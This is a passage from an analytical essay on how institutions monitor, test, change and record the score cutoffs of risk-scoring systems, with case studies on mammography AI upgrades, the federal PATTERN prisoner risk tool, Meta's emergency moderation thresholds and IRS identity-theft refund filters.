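The scores should cover every case, including those the system didn't flag. A bank that receives only yes-or-no flags can audit unflagged payments at random, but it can't focus on those just below the cutoff. In the running example, focusing on those payments would raise the number of missed cases found in 1,000 checks from about four to about 31. With the scores, the bank can also work out how many more cases a lower cutoff would flag before anyone changes the setting.

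The bank needs version notices because using a control chart means assuming that the same model produced all the results. At 100 checked flags a month, the CUSUM chart described earlier would take about four and a half months to detect the fall in PPV. If the vendor releases a new version every quarter without notice, the bank will combine results from two or three models and may mistake a change in the software for a change in its customers.

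Advance notice is better still, because the old and new versions can then run side by side on the same cases. Suppose they agree on 99,000 of the month's 100,000 cases. The new version alone flags 600 of the remaining 1,000, and the old version alone flags the other 400. Reviewers investigate all 1,000 and find 60 true cases in the first group and 20 in the second. The new version therefore catches 40 more true cases and raises 160 more false alarms. If one missed case counts as 18 false alarms, the extra true cases easily outweigh the extra false alarms. This comparison takes far less work than measuring either version's sensitivity, because cases that both versions missed don't affect it and reviewers don't have to find them. Reviewers still need a reliable way to establish the truth about each disputed case.

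The hospital needs the development base rate to correct the scores. If the vendor trained the model on a sample in which 10% of patients were ill and never adjusted the output, a printed risk of 10% means only 2% at a hospital where 2% are ill. A hospital with enough recorded outcomes could discover this error by recalibrating, but a small hospital would depend on the vendor to disclose the development base rate. The vendor should also provide the sensitivity and false positive rate at each possible cutoff, which the hospital needs to estimate a new base rate from the share of patients it flags.

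A right to change the cutoff is of little use if only the manufacturer can alter the setting, as in some tuberculosis software. Access to raw scores can solve part of this problem, because a hospital could apply its own cutoff in its records system without changing the vendor's software. The hospital would still have to consider whether this counts as a change to the product under the EU's rules on substantial modification or the vendor's warranty.

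None of this requires the vendor to reveal its code, and US bank regulators expect banks to monitor vendors' models without it. Vendors reasonably worry about sharing scores, because anyone who sees enough of them can build an imitation of the model, and a thief can use them to learn what gets past it. Confidentiality terms and restricted access would deal with most of that risk, since the bank's monitoring team needs the scores but its customers don't.

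Published guidance can encourage hospitals to ask for these things. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that includes continued monitoring of AI tools. But the guidance doesn't bind vendors, so a hospital has to secure access in its contract, preferably before it signs. An independent hospital has less leverage than a large health system, which can threaten to buy elsewhere, so it might do better to negotiate as part of a group.

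### Testing each version on the same images

Organisations other than the vendor and the user can do some of the work. The UK's breast-screening programme has long tested its human readers with PERFORMS, a scheme that gives them sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes. Researchers used ten of these sets, totalling 600 cases, to compare two consecutive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial cancer-detection tool. More than 1,200 trained readers had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023.

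The old version had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the new version had an AUC of 0.94 and a specificity of 88.2%. Neither AUC nor sensitivity differed significantly between the versions. The new version's sensitivity was 88.7%, against 83.2% for the human readers, whose specificity was 79.0%. The comparison with readers may overstate the software's advantage, because people who know they are taking a test with many cancers may call back more women than they would in a clinic. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy, because the software behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

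A common test set gives an answer quickly and lets an independent body apply the same test to every vendor's product. But 600 cases are too few to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity. If 200 of them were cancers and the two versions disagreed on 9% of those, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The 9% roughly matches the result of the study of 737 screen-detected cancers mentioned earlier, in which researchers in Norway ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 examinations. Besides the 58 cancers that rose to the top score in the newer version, 11 fell below it, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The share with the top score increased from 87.1% to 93.5%, so a programme that flagged only the top score would have become more sensitive to such cancers without changing its cutoff.

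Of 200 interval cancers, 45% had the top score in the old version and 44.5% in the new one. However, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped below it, so nearly a quarter changed category. An independent tester should therefore publish how many cases moved into or out of the top score, as well as the overall sensitivity. A radiologist who has learned which cancers the old version tends to miss may have to relearn this for the new one.

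### What the common images leave out

No fixed test set can measure a clinic's base rate. If a third of the cases in a set were cancers, the new Lunit version's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 79%. At the rate of about 0.8% found by Aberdeen's screening service, the same version would flag about 12% of women, with a PPV of about 6%. These screening estimates are doubtful, because specificity on deliberately difficult images may differ from specificity on ordinary ones.

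A common test set would also not have revealed the problem in Aberdeen. Upgrading the mammography machines would not have changed the stored images, so the tool would have passed with the same score before and after the upgrade. An independent tester could add images from upgraded machines, but only after someone had noticed the upgrade and collected enough images of confirmed cancers from those machines.

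This limitation can help to locate a fault. If one clinic's flag rate jumps and the current version gives its usual results on the common images, the clinic should look at its own equipment and patients. If the results on the common images have changed too, the vendor should explain why. Even a small hospital could do its part, which is to count flags, record equipment changes and check a few cases each month. It might not measure sensitivity precisely, but it would know when to ask for help.

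The approach suits mammograms better than payments because thieves change their methods to evade detection and tumours don't. Last year's frauds may therefore reveal little about how well a model detects this year's. A shared test for banks would need a constant supply of recent confirmed fraud, and it would have to stay secret from thieves. Vendors in any field shouldn't have the test cases, because they could train on them and score higher without improving their products.

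A tester that receives an update only after hospitals have installed it can report problems but not prevent them. Testing an update on 600 stored images should take little time, so a screening programme could reasonably refuse to install any update until it has the results.

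## Who may authorise a change, and how quickly

A screening programme can refuse an untested update only if someone there has the authority to refuse it. Control over a system includes at least four separate powers: pausing the system, moving the cutoff within a range agreed in advance, moving it beyond that range, and changing the model. Mistakes with some of these powers do more harm and take longer to undo than mistakes with others, so it makes sense to give the powers to different people. The table shows one reasonable division for a hospital or bank.

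| Power | Who holds it | How fast | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | The senior person on duty | Hours | Staff who rely on the flags, at once; the oversight committee, the next day |
| Move the cutoff within the agreed range | A named manager, after a quick check of recent cases | One or two days | The same people, and the vendor |
| Move it beyond the range | The committee, or whoever the law names | Days to weeks | Also the people whose cases it affects, and any regulator |
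| Change the model | The vendor or the model's owner, after testing | Months | Everyone who uses the scores |

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that frontline hospital staff report anything suspicious and that a governance committee then formally review it, possibly deactivating the model temporarily. Michigan's sepsis alerts went through this process and were paused three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest using different models at different times of year, which would let a committee approve changes in advance, for example by deciding in summer which model will run in January.

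### Three changes to a prisoner risk score

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons rates prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, which the Justice Department developed under the First Step Act of 2018. It gives each prisoner two scores, one for the risk of any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release and one for the risk of a violent offence. Cut points sort each score into minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the prisoner's overall rating is the higher of the two. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low can earn time credits faster and use them to leave prison early, so a cut point can determine how long someone stays in prison.

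Prison staff have no say over the cut points. Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), they run an automated tool on criteria that the Bureau posts on its website. A warden can make an exception for a prisoner who petitions to use credits despite a medium or high rating, but this doesn't change the cut points. The Attorney General has authority over the tool.

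PATTERN's cut points first changed in January 2020, when the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using a revised version that the Attorney General had approved in consultation with an independent review committee. The Bureau's *FSA Training Plan* had set the limit for minimum risk at 21 on the men's violence score. The limit was now 6. That spring the Attorney General told prisons to prioritise people who posed minimal risk for home confinement, so the rating could affect whether someone stayed in a prison with COVID-19. In ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus*, a Bureau spokesman confirmed that it had revised the categories without telling the public. Blayne Davis, who was serving a sentence for fraud in Louisiana, scored 7 and learned of the new limit from a chart that staff had printed from the Bureau's intranet.

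The tightening was probably smaller than a drop from 21 to 6 suggests. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) explains that the points for individual items changed along with the cut points, so a 7 may not mean the same thing on the new scale as on the old one. The share of prisoners rated minimum risk is a better guide. It was roughly 20% under the 2019 rules, according to ProPublica, and about 16% in November 2020, based on counts in the Institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). That suggests some tightening, although by then the Bureau had also sent thousands of prisoners home.

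The lack of notice is harder to excuse, because the law requires the department to publish its method. The new cut points seem to have appeared only in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Implementation Fiscal Year 2020 90-Day Report* (2020), dated June, about five months after the Bureau began using the revised tool. The department printed one of them incorrectly, giving the limit for minimum risk on the men's general score as 10 instead of 8. Independent consultants found this and three other scoring errors that autumn, and the Bureau reassessed the 1,745 people whose category the errors had changed.

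In their report, the consultants originally announced a far larger reassessment, covering the 14,170 prisoners whose category would change under a provisional new version. For that version, they had re-estimated the weight of each item from corrected data. The National Institute of Justice withdrew the plan because the Attorney General had not approved the new version. The Bureau could therefore correct misprints within weeks, but prisoners waited until May 2022 for a corrected model.

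It is unclear whether the wait did more harm than good. Under the provisional version, about 2,900 prisoners rated medium risk belonged in a lower category, and about 2,600 rated low belonged in a higher one. Moving faster would have hurt almost as many people as it helped. The pandemic had also stopped many of the programmes through which prisoners were meant to earn credits.

Strict control of the cut points did not address a bigger source of error, which was manual scoring. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated every prisoner's rating by computer, more than 20% of prisoners, or at least 26,000 people, fell into a different category from the one staff had recorded. The Bureau automated the scoring in 2021 to fix this.

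In April 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland deliberately changed the cut points, this time with some public warning. A spokeswoman had described the option three months earlier in WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022). About three weeks before the planned start on 7 May, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gave Congress the new score ranges, the reoffending rate in each category and the expected effect by race. The department changed only the general score's cut points. It kept those for violence as a safeguard, because a medium or high violence rating still overrides a low general one.

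The department expected the share of men rated minimum or low on the general score to rise from 44.0% to 55.2%, and the share of women from 78.3% to 83.2%. It based these projections on people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years. If the same changes applied to the roughly 123,000 men and 7,800 women in custody in November 2020, about 14,000 men and 400 women would move into the lower-risk group. Fewer would have benefited, because of the violence score and a list of excluded crimes.

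Publishing the figures also lets outsiders check them. The department reported that white men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower-risk group, and that the new cut points would reduce this to 1.42. But its own percentages for the new cut points, 65.2% and 43.1%, give a ratio of 1.51, so the gap narrowed by less than the department told Congress. Moving a cut point also does not change the scores, and NPR (2022) reported that the tool still overestimated Black women's risk compared with white women's. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found continuing differences of this kind among both men and women.

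Congress may hear less about the next change. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 GAO audit, the Attorney General must still review, validate and publish the system every year, but the duty to send Congress an annual report expired in 2025.

### Meta's emergency cutoffs

In late 2023 Meta's software removed a video showing the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The user appealed unsuccessfully to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the Board selected the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024).

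Violent and graphic posts surged after the attacks of 7 October and Israel's military response. According to the Oversight Board, Meta then lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. The change applied to the policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta's software removed the hospital video under the graphic violence policy, so the lower threshold may have caused the removal.

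Meta could lower the cutoffs quickly because nobody outside the company had to agree. It was much slower to reverse the change. Meta described the lower cutoffs as temporary, but the Oversight Board found that it still had not restored the old ones on 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attacks.

Outside review came late too. The Board's expedited procedure produces a decision within 30 days, but according to Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), the Board took up the second of its two cases, a video of the abductions, on 7 December. A shock lasting three weeks would have ended long before then. The Board decided both cases on 19 December, overturning the original removals.

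Two posts also can't show how many mistakes the lower cutoffs caused. Meta had removed the hostage video under its policy on dangerous organisations, which is not among the four policies the Oversight Board lists. Appeals come only from users willing to pursue them. Meta could have learned more by checking a random sample of posts scoring between the new and old cutoffs.

Meta did try to soften the effect of mistakes. It withheld the "strikes" it normally adds to a user's record when its software removes a post for matching a bank of prohibited images and videos. By the cost formula, it is reasonable to accept more false alarms when each does less harm. But news loses much of its value in a few weeks, and a video restored after the events it records are over has lost most of its audience. The Board also objected that Meta kept the restored hospital video out of its recommendations.

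In January 2025 Meta moved its cutoffs in the opposite direction, announcing that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post and would wait for a user to complain about less serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less harmful material in return for removing fewer innocent posts. Meta's executives could make both changes on their own authority, even though the 2023 change was an emergency measure and this one was a lasting judgement about which errors matter more.

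### Fast decisions and the people who bear them

A committee that meets once a month can miss a three-week shock entirely. A manager acting alone can respond the same day, but may know little about the harm the change does elsewhere, or have reason to ignore it. U.S. Bank's managers kept their alert thresholds high partly to avoid hiring investigators, and the harm from the crimes they missed fell on the public.

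The direction of the change therefore matters as much as its size. Extra sepsis alerts mostly burden staff, whereas extra flags on benefits claims burden claimants. An institution could let one manager move the cutoff by a limited amount in the direction that mostly burdens the institution itself, and require a second signature for any move in the other direction.

Approving limits on threshold changes in advance lets people debate those limits before an emergency, when they have time. A vendor's predetermined change control plan sets such limits for medical devices. They work only for the kinds of shock that someone foresaw, and a range wide enough for every possible emergency would do little to restrict changes.

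A temporary change also needs an expiry date, because nobody feels responsible for ending it. The old cutoff must return automatically unless someone renews the new one. The person who renews it should not be the person who made the change, or renewal will soon become a habit. The old cutoff could return in the middle of the surge, so the review should take place a few days before the expiry date.

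Review afterwards can change the rules for next time and compensate some of the people affected, but it can't undo an extra month in prison. It is weakest when the people who suffered the errors don't know that anything changed, and Davis found out only because he kept asking.

### A threefold rise in a fortnight

Suppose a hospital group has the scores and costs of the running example, with 100,000 cases a month and one missed case counting as much as 18 false alarms. An infection spreads, and over a fortnight the base rate rises from 2% to 6%. It stays there for three weeks and then drops back, so the peak runs from day 14 to day 35. As before, the usual raw cutoff is 1.645 and the best cutoff at the peak is 1.186.

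The duty manager sees that flags have risen by nearly half. Pausing the system would be a serious mistake, because it would do more harm than good unless staff found about 95% of the flagged cases in time without it. If they found none, each day of the pause would do as much harm as about 2,700 false alarms.

A new scanner could also have produced the same rise in flags. The manager can check quickly by investigating 100 recent cases that scored very close to the cutoff. About 15 should be true cases if the base rate has tripled, about five if the scores still mean what they did, and about three if a new scanner has inflated them. Lowering the cutoff only if ten or more are true cases would be the right decision about 19 times in 20. The check takes a day or two if a laboratory test settles each case, but it would not have worked for sepsis in April 2020, when it was unclear what counted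 as a true case.

Suppose the check is complete by day 16. The committee agreed months ago that the manager may lower the cutoff as far as 1.4, about halfway to the best setting of 1.186. The change lapses after 14 days unless a second manager renews it, which happens once. The table compares this with two alternatives that lower the cutoff straight to 1.186. In one, the committee makes the change at its next meeting on day 28 and reverses it four weeks later. In the other, the manager acts alone with no expiry date, and the cutoff stays low for nine weeks, about as long as Meta's had stayed low by 11 December. All amounts are in false alarms, relative to leaving the cutoff unchanged.

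| Rule | Cutoff | In force | Harm avoided at the peak | Harm added afterwards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee only | 1.186 | Days 28–56 | 1,100 | 2,000 | −900 |
| Manager alone, no expiry | 1.186 | Days 16–79 | 3,000 | 4,300 | −1,300 |
| Agreed range with expiry | 1.4 | Days 16–44 | 2,400 | 200 | 2,100 |

Both alternatives do worse than leaving the cutoff alone. The committee changes it too late and then keeps the change too long. The manager changes it in time, but the losses from the extra weeks outweigh the gain.

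Most of the advantage comes from the expiry date. A manager who went straight to 1.186 with the same expiry date would also come out about 2,100 ahead. The narrower range limits the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If the real cause were a scanner that added 0.24 to every score, four weeks at 1.4 would do as much harm as about 2,300 false alarms, compared with 5,800 at 1.186.

Going only halfway also loses little of the benefit when the diagnosis is right, because lowering the cutoff first adds the riskiest of the cases previously excluded. At the peak, a cutoff of 1.4 provides nearly 80% of the benefit of the best setting, with about 12,800 flags a month instead of 16,500. The committee can therefore take a week or more to consider a move beyond the range. A tenfold rise would require a faster decision, so the rules should let the committee meet at short notice for one. Changing the model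 can wait until the surge is over, since three weeks of cases, many without confirmed outcomes, are a poor basis for a new one.

Ward staff and the laboratory need to know before the cutoff changes, because the number of flags will rise by another third. The vendor needs to know as well, or it may mistake the change for drift when it compares sites.

The review afterwards can focus on the extra flags, the cases that scored between 1.4 and 1.645 while the change was in force. At the assumed costs, the change did more good than harm if more than one in 19 of these flags was correct. About one in nine would be correct at the peak, but only about one in 26 once the base rate had returned to 2%.

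## What a record of retuning should show

A review can judge a temporary cutoff only if someone recorded the cutoff and when it applied. In the running example, at a base rate of 2%, lowering the cutoff from 1.645 to 1.4 raises the number of flags from 6,500 to about 9,600 a month and reduces positive predictive value (PPV) from 25% to 18%. A new scanner that adds 0.245 to every score has the same effect at the old cutoff. Without a record, an analyst who finds these figures a year later can't tell whether a manager lowered the cutoff or a faulty scanner raised the scores. If the change came halfway through a month, that month's PPV is 21%, which isn't the PPV at either setting.

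*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a sensible test for any log, which is whether a later investigator can establish "what was the system, and what changed". Stored raw scores partly meet this test, because the lowest flagged score shows roughly where the cutoff was. But they don't show who moved it or what that person expected to happen.

A decision to leave the cutoff alone after an alarm needs a record too. The two-standard-error control chart described earlier gives a false alarm about once every four years. One alarm could be chance, but two in one year would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. If the manager who dismissed the first alarm left no note, the manager who gets the second may dismiss it too. At TD Bank, dated entries would have shown who considered each warning about the bank's old monitoring settings and why they did nothing.

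### How the IRS changed its refund filters

Before the IRS pays a refund, it runs the tax return through filters that look for identity theft, in which a thief files in someone else's name. It had 76 of these filters in the 2025 filing season. When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund until it has confirmed who filed, either from its own data or by writing to the taxpayer.

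TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit dated 13 May, found that the filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, counting up to November 2025. The IRS adjusts the filters' criteria and thresholds as fraud schemes change. (A threshold here is a minimum dollar amount, not a cutoff on a risk score, but moving it also changes who is flagged.)

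In 2024 the IRS extended some filters to a kind of return they had previously excluded, because it had seen more fraud in those returns. TIGTA redacted the description of these returns but published the results. Selections rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%.

The 50% is an average over old and new selections. Legitimate selections rose by about 114,000 and other selections by about 71,000. If the old criteria would have selected much the same returns in both years, about 62% of the extra selections were legitimate.

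That could still be a good trade-off. The IRS says it takes about 18 months to resolve a victim's case, but posts a legitimate return within 13 days on average after the taxpayer proves their identity. Judged by delay alone, missing one theft is as bad as holding about 42 legitimate returns, so the change was worthwhile if roughly 3,000 of the extra selections were real thefts. But the 13 days exclude the time taxpayers take to prove their identity, which TIGTA did not assess. If the whole delay were 40 days, the change would have had to catch about 8,000 thefts.

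According to the audit, the share of selections that were legitimate fell by three percentage points across all the filters, from 55% in 2023 to 52% in 2024. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier* reports this correctly, but Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* (2026) reported a reduction "by 52%", which would have left about 26%.

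Even those three points may not mean the filters improved. For the changed filters, TIGTA used data from January 2025 for the 2023 returns and from February 2025 for the 2024 returns. If the overall figures have the same dates, taxpayers selected in 2024 had about a year less to prove their returns were legitimate. By the audit's rounded counts, about 55% of the returns selected in calendar year 2024 were legitimate (2.4 million of 4.4 million).

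The IRS also runs a weekly analysis that releases returns its filters have selected if they have a low probability of identity theft, without confirming who filed them. It released almost 634,000 of these returns from 2023 to 2025. If the IRS leaves such returns out of its count, releasing about six more legitimate returns per 100 selected would lower the legitimate share of those counted from 55% to 52% with no change to the filters. The record should therefore state when each error rate was calculated and which cases it includes.

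The share of selections that were thefts (PPV) is much less certain. By December 2024 the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of that year's selections, or 4%. Since 55% were legitimate, PPV was between 4% and 45%. Some of the other 1.8 million returns may have come from legitimate filers who never answered the letter, as happened with genuine claimants in California.

The filters did worse by this measure in 2018. *Fraud Detection Filters*, a blog post from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the independent office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, gives "false positive rates" for January to early October of that year. They were 63% for the identity theft filters and 81% for the filters aimed at other refund fraud. These are the shares of flags that were wrong. The standard false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate returns that are flagged, is far lower. In 2024 the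 2.4 million legitimate returns selected were 1.4% of all returns filed.

A record of retuning should give more than one measure, because the same change could look like a success by one and a failure by another. In 2018, legitimate refunds were delayed by about 40 days. The IRS preferred to track its "operational performance rate", the share of selected returns that its wage checks had not released within two weeks. That rate can improve while the filters select more legitimate returns, provided the IRS releases them quickly. Early in 2019, two filters more than doubled their selections, and by late February the IRS had already identified more than half of the returns selected by one of them for release.

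The IRS keeps some count of its decisions not to act. In the 2025 fiscal year it received 312 fraud alerts through a partnership with states and tax companies. It acted on 94, in some cases by adjusting or creating a filter, and decided that the other 218 needed no further action. To learn from those 218 decisions, an auditor would also need to know the reasons for them.

### Which rules would capture a new cutoff

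The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and vendors and deploying institutions will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, but the Act doesn't specifically list a change of cutoff as an event to record. Six months is also too short for some outcomes. The interval cancers that would reveal a bad breast-screening cutoff, for example, can take two years to appear. The vendor's technical documentation is more useful, because the vendor must keep it for ten years and describe in it the relevant changes it has made to the system.

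Since January 2025, certified health record software in the US has had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool it offers, including how well the tool performs and how its developer will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists release and revision dates among the items that earlier rules required for clinical decision support, but the 31 items for predictive tools don't include them. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published its final deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the requirement to provide the 31 items will no longer apply from 28 December, and neither will developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

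ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' governance and safety teams. Those teams will now have to get the information through their contracts with vendors. Even under the old rule, they would have learned little about cutoffs, because they couldn't tell from new performance figures whether the vendor had moved the cutoff, when, or by how much.

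If an FDA change control plan covers a new cutoff, the vendor has to document the change and its test results. But a hospital that chooses a setting the software already offers is not changing the vendor's design, so the vendor's records don't have to include the hospital's decision.

| Record | If the vendor moves the cutoff | If the hospital moves it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Yes, as a relevant change | Only if it is a substantial modification |
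| EU event logs | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| US information on predictive tools, until 28 December 2026 | New performance figures at most | No |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, if the plan covers cutoffs | No |

So the rules are weakest where the deploying institution has control. The institution's existing logs may not help much either, because the audit logs of health record systems don't capture the use of AI models (*A global log for medical AI*, 2025).

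### The AEGIS log

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose software to manage updates to medical AI and keep a log of each decision. They argue that US and EU rules leave open what an audit trail should contain. Whenever a developer retrains a model, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of cases and makes one of four decisions. In their sepsis example, the main rules are:

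- **Reject** if sensitivity is below 65%.
- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval** if 30–70% of the inputs it monitors have shifted.
- **Approve** if the version passes every check.

AEGIS separately raises an alarm if the version already in use seems to be failing on new patients. For every decision, it must log the performance figures, the "threshold/margin values used", the drift statistics and the reason. It also logs a hash of each dataset, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

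The researchers tested AEGIS on hospital records through 11 rounds of training. They designed the last five rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch unplanned drift. A separate test on real differences between two hospitals was more informative, because the software detected the change of hospital every time with batches of 500 patients but only 11% of the time with batches of 200. A log entry that reports no drift therefore means little unless it gives the number of patients.

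The sepsis results also show why the log should include the score cutoff itself. Between two successive versions, sensitivity rose from 70% to 82% and the false positive rate from 4% to 14%, while AUC stayed at about 0.92. If about 9% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, the share of patients flagged doubled from 10% to 20%. AEGIS approved both versions. The study's method sets the cutoff by aiming for 75% sensitivity, but the results table lists no cutoffs, so a reader can't tell whether the cutoff or the scores changed.

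The "threshold/margin values" in the log seem to be the pass marks for new versions, such as the 65% floor, and they belong in the record too. In a second test, on brain scans, five rejections became approvals when new versions were allowed to score up to 0.019 worse than the last approved one, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the list of required items doesn't include who approved a change or when it expires. *ClinGuard* (2026), a similar proposal for coordinating clinical care, gives each policy a named owner and keeps a log that staff can add to but not rewrite.

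### A completed entry

The table gives two entries for the hospital group in the running example, which handles 100,000 cases a month. The first records the temporary change described in the previous section, made when an infection tripled the base rate. The second records an alarm that led to no change. Expected and observed errors cover the 14 days after each decision.

| Field | Cutoff lowered | Cutoff left alone |
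|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 January, 09:00 | 14 September, 11:00 |
| Old and new cutoff | 1.645 to 1.4 | 1.645, no change |
| Model version | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Trigger | Flags up 46% in a fortnight | Only 14 of 100 checked flags correct; lower limit 16 |
| Check | 15 true cases among 100 scoring close to 1.645; 5 expected if scores still meant the same | 49 of 200 new flags correct; 50 expected at the usual PPV, 36 if it had fallen to 18% |
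| Base rate estimate | 6% (plausible range 4–10%) | 2% |
| Expected errors | 3,540 false alarms, 390 missed cases (2,190 and 560 at the old cutoff) | 2,290 false alarms, 190 missed cases |
| Observed errors, added later | About 3,730 false alarms, 450 missed cases (range 220–800) | About 2,230 false alarms, 175 missed cases (range 50–450) |
| Approver | Duty manager, within the committee's limit of 1.4 | Duty manager |
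| Expiry or next check | 3 February; second manager renewed to 17 February | 14 October |

The manager should write down the expected errors before the change takes effect, and nobody should edit them afterwards. Otherwise people may be tempted to decide later that they had expected the result. The first entry also gives the expected errors at the old cutoff, because 3,540 false alarms would look like a mistake to anyone who didn't know that the change should prevent about 170 missed cases.

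The observed figures for missed cases have wide ranges because they come from checking only 1,000 unflagged cases each time, but they still rule out a disastrous number of misses. For the renewal, the second manager needs separate results for the extra flags that the lower cutoff produces. If reviewers check 100 of those flags and find 12 true cases, the rate is well above the break-even rate of one in 19, so the lower cutoff is still worthwhile.

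Each entry should also include the definition of a true case, and any change to that definition should get a new entry. A hospital that began counting severe COVID-19 as sepsis in April 2020 would have changed its measured PPV even if the cutoff and the model stayed the same.

### Keeping cutoffs from fraudsters

A hospital could publish these entries in full, since no patient gains by scoring just below a sepsis cutoff. Banks and tax agencies have a good reason not to, because people could use the cutoffs to avoid detection. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and so many customers split their deposits to stay under the limit that Congress made this a crime in 1986. If the IRS published the minimum dollar amounts in its filters, thieves could claim slightly less. A cutoff on a model's score is harder to exploit because a thief doesn't know what a payment would score, but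 someone with enough stolen cards can learn by trial and error which payments go through.

Confidential audits answer most of the objection, because auditors can publish a cutoff's errors without revealing the cutoff. TIGTA's auditors obtained the actual identity theft filters, then published how many more returns one change had selected and how many of those were legitimate. These figures give a thief little information but show taxpayers that the change more than tripled selections of one kind of return.

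It does have drawbacks. Taxpayers can't tell whether they belong to the group that the IRS began to select, or argue that the criterion is unfair to them. The audit also appeared more than two years after the 2024 filing season began, and by then the IRS could have held the same people's refunds in three successive years. An auditor also sees only what it chooses to examine. Neither the audit nor the IRS's count of confirmed thefts measures how much fraud the filters missed. GAO's *TAX FRAUD* (2026) estimates that the government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud of all kinds, but that range is far too wide to show how much the filters missed.

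Without a regular audit, outsiders may have to sue for the figures. In October 2026, a lawsuit made public records from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not.

A bank or tax agency could give its auditor each full entry immediately and publish a shorter version within a few months. The public version would give the date of the change, the number of flags before and after, and the share that were wrong, but leave out the criterion and cutoff. The institution could also publish the old cutoff once it no longer helps anyone evade the current one. The auditor, not the institution, should decide when that is.
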